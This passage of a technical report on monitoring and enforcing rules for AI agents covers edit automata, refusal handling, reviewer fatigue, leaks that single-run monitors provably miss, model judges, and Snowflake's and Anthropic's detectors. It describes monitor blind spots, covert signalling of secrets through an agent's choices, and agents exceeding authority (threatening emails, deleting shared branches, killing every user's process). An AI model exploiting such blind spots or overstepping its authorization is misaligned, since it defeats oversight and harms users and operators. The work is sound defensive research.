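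The trial should last long enough to include unusual work. For the finance assistant, that means at least one month-end, when it reads more ledgers and pays more invoices. The company can then enforce one rule at a time, first on a small share of sessions. This stage is necessary because log-only mode can't measure how many tasks the agent completes after refusals.

### Choosing a response to a forbidden action

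Once enforcement is on, the monitor needs a response for each kind of violation.

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | signs that an attacker controls the agent | leaves work half done |
| Refuse and explain | mistakes the agent can correct | the explanation may help a hijacked agent look for gaps |
| Ask a person | cases the rules can't decide | slow, and reviewers get tired |
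| Substitute or add an action | a known, safe correction | the monitor may do something nobody wanted |

ActGov bases its response on the type of rule. It denies any action that breaks a hard limit, so people aren't asked to approve actions that should never happen. In less certain cases, such as when the model has made up an argument, it asks for approval or escalates.

Substituting or adding actions requires a more powerful monitor than Schneider's security automaton. An edit automaton can let an action through, suppress it, or insert other actions. If an agent tries to store a note containing a social security number, the automaton can suppress the call and insert one with the number removed. If an in-car assistant tries to turn on the air conditioning with a window open, the automaton can close the window first.

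An edit automaton can also hold actions back and release them later, which lets it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose money that leaves one account must always arrive in another. The automaton can hold the withdrawal until the agent requests the matching deposit and then release both. If the deposit request never comes, neither action happens. This works only if the agent can continue without the withdrawal's result.

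Hublet and colleagues study what enforcers can do when they must respond at once. They sort events by the enforcer's power over them. In their example, the enforcer can keep a door closed or close an open one, but it can't open a door, and it can only observe someone knocking. One of their policies forbids opening a door within five time units of closing it, and requires an open door to close within five. Door 1 opens at time 0, door 2 closes at time 1, and someone tries to open door 2 at time 5. The enforcer blocks that attempt and closes door 1.

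They prove that an enforcer can guarantee a policy of this type exactly when the policy can be written in a form that lets the enforcer remedy every violation, either by suppressing an event that is about to happen or by causing one that is missing. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property, but no enforcer of this kind can guarantee it. No program can decide in every case whether a policy is enforceable, but a program can check whether a given policy is already in the required form.

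A correction may itself break the policy, so the enforcer checks again after each one until no more are needed. This process always ends because, in this model, the enforcer can't both suppress and cause the same kind of event, so it never undoes its own correction. EnfPoly, which implements this enforcer, took at most 50% longer than MonPoly took just to detect violations. The tests used randomly generated rules and logs, so results may differ for real policies.

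In the finance assistant example, the monitor can suppress payments and cause credential removals, but it can only observe a supplier's price change. A monitor that can remove credentials could enforce the ten-minute limit that a stop-only monitor can't. However, EnfPoly responds only when an event arrives, and a crashed assistant produces no events. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents EnfGuard, which can issue commands at any time and so could remove the credential on schedule, provided the credential service is running.

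The company should approve in advance a short list of actions that the monitor can insert, such as lookups and credential removals. The monitor also has to tell the agent what it changed. If it silently cut a $900 payment to the $500 left in the budget, the agent would report the invoice as fully paid.

### Stuck agents and tired reviewers

Agents differ in how they react to a refusal. Hagverdiyev let each model make one more decision after a refusal. With the ordinary task-limited credential, Qwen3 4B continued safely in all 113 cases, but Mistral 7B did so in only 83 of 154. A model continued safely if it made a successful permitted request or called no tool, so the figures don't measure whether it finished the task. Recovery after a refusal was similarly uneven in the Sapien tests.

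A refusal is more useful if it explains what would make the action acceptable. For example, an agent can wait if it learns that the budget resets at midnight, or ask a manager if it learns that an invoice needs a manager's approval. Without this information, the agent may repeat the request until it runs out of time. The monitor can stop this by handing the task and its history to a person after a set number of refusals.

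A monitor can also refer too many decisions to people. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes 39 seconds, the median time with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If the monitor refers 2% of the actions to a person, the reviews take about 13 minutes a day. At 30%, they take three and a quarter hours, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

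The company can send reviewers fewer requests by refusing clear violations outright and grouping related actions into one approval with exact terms. It can also mix in a few unsafe test requests that have no real effect even if approved. If reviewers approve these, their other approvals are weak evidence that anyone checked the action.

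## Finding violations that rules over one run miss

A monitor can enforce every rule in its policy and still miss a violation that no single run reveals. It also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has stated precisely, such as one requiring the agent's work to serve the user's aim. To find these violations, a company has to compare several runs of the same agent or have a language model read whole trajectories.

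### The same free slots, a different offer

Pandey and colleagues explain relational properties with the scheduling assistant described earlier, whose offers may depend on whether a slot is free but not on why a slot is busy. Two runs show how it can break this rule:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | the same as in run B | the same as in run A |
| Hidden reason for one busy slot | an ordinary meeting | a confidential interview |
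| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In both runs, the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free times and offers one of them. But the offer changes when only the hidden reason changes, so it depends on information the assistant wasn't allowed to use. A colleague who knew this habit could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

For any two runs *t* and *t′* of the same request, the rule is

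if *D*(*t*) = *D*(*t′*), then *α*(*t*) = *α*(*t′*).

Here *D* selects the private information that the purpose permits, which is the free/busy status of each slot. *α* selects the parts of the disclosure that matter, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. Someone has to choose both functions, which can take a lot of judgement for realistic work.

The researchers rebuilt the example in LangGraph, a common agent framework. Their guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of data and consent, and it allowed all three steps in both runs. The different offers could result from a harmless way of breaking ties, a planted instruction or deliberate signalling, and the guard couldn't distinguish between these causes.

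### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a monitor receives a single run *t*. The rule can only compare *t* with itself, and a run always makes the same disclosure as itself, so every run complies on its own. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, and it detects none of these violations.

The proof holds however the monitor decides, even if the monitor is a person or a perfect model that reads the complete record. An assistant that always offers slot 11 when those slots are free would produce run B without leaking anything, so a monitor that blocked run B would also block that innocent assistant.

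The theorem matters only if the assistant has some freedom in what it discloses. If the company required it to offer the earliest free slot, the free/busy list would determine the offer, and an ordinary monitor could check the offer from one run. This fix is simple, but it makes the assistant less useful.

### The ways out and what they cost

One option is to accept false alarms and have the monitor block every proposal made after the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots. This would stop every leak but also nearly all legitimate proposals, much as over-labelling blocked a harmless email about a delivery date.

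A monitor that may make mistakes can do better if leaks tend to look unusual. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes states another customer's data. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of records from clean runs and *P*₁ the distribution from leaking runs. The balanced accuracy of any single-run monitor, which is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean runs it approves, is at most

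½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When the assistant states another customer's plausible address, TV can be 0, in which case no monitor can do better than guessing. When it gives a blood type as a delivery address, a monitor can in principle be right every time. On obvious leaks like this, a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

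A second option is to compare runs. The monitor repeats the request with different hidden data and checks whether the disclosure changes. The repeat run takes as much computation as the original and needs copies of the tools that don't send real messages. Comparing runs before each disclosure makes the user wait. An offline audit avoids the delay but finds a leak only after it has happened. None of the six safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

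Xu found that having a model imagine the second run, which would be cheaper than a real one, doesn't work. Models that imagined the second run and applied a comparison rule scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, but they scored 90.0% when given a real second run and the same rule. The imagined value matched the real one in only 1.2% of cases. When it didn't match, the model had usually repeated the value it had already seen.

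The third option is prevention, where the step that writes the proposal receives only the free/busy list, so the reasons can't influence it. Pandey and colleagues note that this may require an extra run and loses any help the hidden information would have provided. For example, the assistant could no longer suggest moving a lunch that the user had marked as flexible. For a narrow purpose such as scheduling, prevention is still the most attractive option because it doesn't depend on detecting anything.

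### Why random agents make comparison statistical

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a harmless assistant may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next. Different offers in two runs therefore don't prove a violation. The auditor has to check whether the hidden reason changes the probability of each offer. *PACE* (2026) uses a standard of this kind as a yardstick. When only a secret differs, an observer shouldn't be able to tell the outputs apart by more than a small margin *δ*.

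No finite number of runs is enough to tell for certain whether an agent leaks, because a leaking agent and a harmless one could both produce the same sample. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the size of the difference. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 50% of the time when the hidden reason is a meeting and 60% of the time when it is an interview. An auditor who uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 390 runs with each reason. If the difference is only one percentage point, the auditor needs about 39,000 runs with each.

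Harmless variation also makes it hard to decide what to compare. If the monitor blocks whenever two replies differ at all, it raises a false alarm every time clean replies differ, which for freely worded text is close to 100% of the time. Xu tested a narrow comparison of only the value the user had asked for and a broad comparison of everything.

| What the monitor compares | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere in the reply | Clean replies flagged |
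|---|---|---|---|
| Requested value only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A comparison that checks only one part of the reply misses leaks elsewhere in it, however many times the runs are repeated. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which parts of a disclosure could reveal a secret. For the scheduling assistant, these might be the slots offered, their order and any stated reason.

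### Nine judges and one audited agent

Pandey and colleagues tested whether real models have the blind spot that the theorem describes. Nine models each judged ten versions of the scheduling example three times. They first judged each action separately and then received both runs together. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model blocked or flagged something.

| Judge | Leaking run, one action at a time | Harmless run, one action at a time | Openly forbidden message | Both leaking runs together |
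|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |

When they saw single actions, eight of the nine judges never blocked the leaking run. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it three times, but it also blocked a harmless run once, so this looks like general caution. All nine blocked an openly forbidden message every time, so they don't simply approve everything. Llama-4-Maverick's result of 17 shows that a judge can have the necessary information and still miss the violation.

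The last column may overstate how well the judges do, because the published counts don't include harmless pairs. A judge that flagged every pair would also score 30. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a judge that saw only the request and the final reply seemed to catch 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault. But it flagged clean runs just as often, because those faults didn't change the reply and the judge's input was therefore identical to that of a clean run. A test of paired judges should therefore report how often they flag harmless pairs.

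Pandey and colleagues also looked for the leak in a working agent. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 scheduling tasks that had the same free slots and differed only in the hidden reason. It didn't leak in any of 80 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on the leak rate at 3.7%. An early analysis wrongly reported a leak because the program counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasing, though the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions.

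The theorem proves that single-run monitors can't catch this kind of leak. Whether agents commit it is a separate question, and the audit found no sign that this one does. That weakens the case for comparing runs everywhere, especially since the same researchers did see an agent exceed a cumulative limit, which a single-run monitor can prevent. But the good result came from the model's behaviour, and the next model may behave differently. A rate just under 3.7% would also mean up to 37 leaks in 1,000 proposals. A company could reasonably reserve repeated audits for cases where a pattern would do real harm, such as an agent that handles medical appointments or job interviews.

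### Rules that nobody can write down exactly

Suppose a manager asks the finance assistant to recover a $40 refund from a supplier. The assistant sends thirty increasingly threatening emails and offers to end a contract. Each email goes to an approved recipient, and the assistant shares no confidential data and moves no money. It has stopped serving the manager's aim, but it would be hard to write a formula that forbids this behavior and still allows a firm reminder.

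All the evidence is in one trajectory, so there is no need to compare runs, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Sapien uses a model to answer small questions of interpretation, each about one argument of one call. A trajectory detector instead gives a model the sequence of requests, actions and results, and has it judge whether the agent or its user is doing something dangerous.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used such a detector to monitor tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The system checked actions after they had happened, but OpenAI hoped that faster checks could eventually run before the actions.

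### What Snowflake's detector flagged

In 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of 610 internal sessions that its trajectory detector had flagged. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorization and the outcomes.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
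| Possible violation | 2 | 0.3% |
| Confirmed violation | 21 | 3.4% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were violations, only 8% of the flagged sessions would be real cases. Snowflake says these figures don't represent accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, so they also don't show what it missed.

Most of the false alarms were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorized the work. Snowflake also describes a separate three-week trial in which the detector initially found risky activity for every member of a group of security testers. After it accounted for the authorized scope of their tests, it issued no alerts in the roughly 6,000 sessions.

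A second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, and the detector flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had ended a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two cases involved software work that looked like someone mapping a network. Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 trajectories a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most 36 a day, which a small team can review.

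The detector should therefore receive the record of authorization along with the actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) provides a way to test whether a detector uses that record. Each of its 50 scenarios presents the same operation in four authorization contexts, so a detector that reacts only to the operation will misjudge some of these cases.

### Fixed rules or model judgement

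A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the agent's explanation is, and a team can test it before any agent runs. But it covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Whether the deletion is allowed depends on what the user meant, so a rule about the delete command would either block useful work or miss the mistake.

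In auto mode, a model makes this judgement before the action runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This prevents the agent from persuading the model to approve an action, and it keeps most planted instructions out of the model's input. But the model can't always tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the ID may have come from a query or the agent may have made it up.

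On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the shared history.

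Even when error rates are small, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the system would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be justified. In auto mode a false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. False alarms are more harmful if each one starts an investigation of an employee.

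Human approval isn't necessarily a safer alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. The experiment tested individual, clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than a long drift away from the user's aim.

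Formal checks and model judges can also disagree about the same record. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both to decide whether the tool results in 1,917 runs supported the agents' answers. The formal check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected if their decisions were unrelated. These figures imply that fewer than half of the answers the model accepted passed the formal check, so a team can't assume that one method can replace the other.

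A company also can't assume that a judge's error rates will stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates depend on the trajectories the judge reads, so in general they don't carry over from one agent to another. When a company changes its agent's model, it should again have people review a random sample of trajectories. The sample has to include some that the judge approved, because otherwise the company can't estimate how many violations the judge misses.

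### Combining them

In auto mode, some fixed rules allow safe actions, such as reading files, without consulting the model. Others ban actions such as sending secrets outside, and Anthropic designed the model never to override these bans, even if the user asks. The model judges all other actions. The finance company could similarly let a model refuse a payment or refer it to a person, but never approve one that breaks the $5,000 cap.

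Rules can also decide when to consult a model, which saves money. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use rules about single events and sequences to select suspicious actions, such as an outgoing transfer after a read of sensitive data. A model then examines each selected action together with the recent history. They tested this on 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs of workplace tasks.

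| Actions the model examined | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those the tuned rules selected | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the system detected seven fewer unsafe runs. Zhang and colleagues examined ten runs that only the full check caught. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by number, without the button's name. In the other five, the model examined the decisive action but judged it too leniently.

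The false alarm rate is uncertain, since the same tuned system flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a smaller validation set. The model's provider also refused some requests to examine malicious records, and the researchers counted those runs as detected. The selective system caught only 37% of unsafe runs before Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also examined the selected actions, tuned the rules and instructions on past failures. Hastily written selection rules can therefore lose most of the benefit.

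This arrangement saves money only on running the model. The fixed bans and budgets should still apply to every action, including those that the selection rules skip. A company can also have a model read a random sample of complete trajectories later. That won't stop the first violation of a new kind, but it can reveal a pattern to turn into a fixed rule. The model's instructions should specify what to look for. In Mohammadi's tests, a judge that saw every step missed some of the hidden faults when asked only about the final reply, but separated faulty runs from clean ones perfectly when told to check each step.
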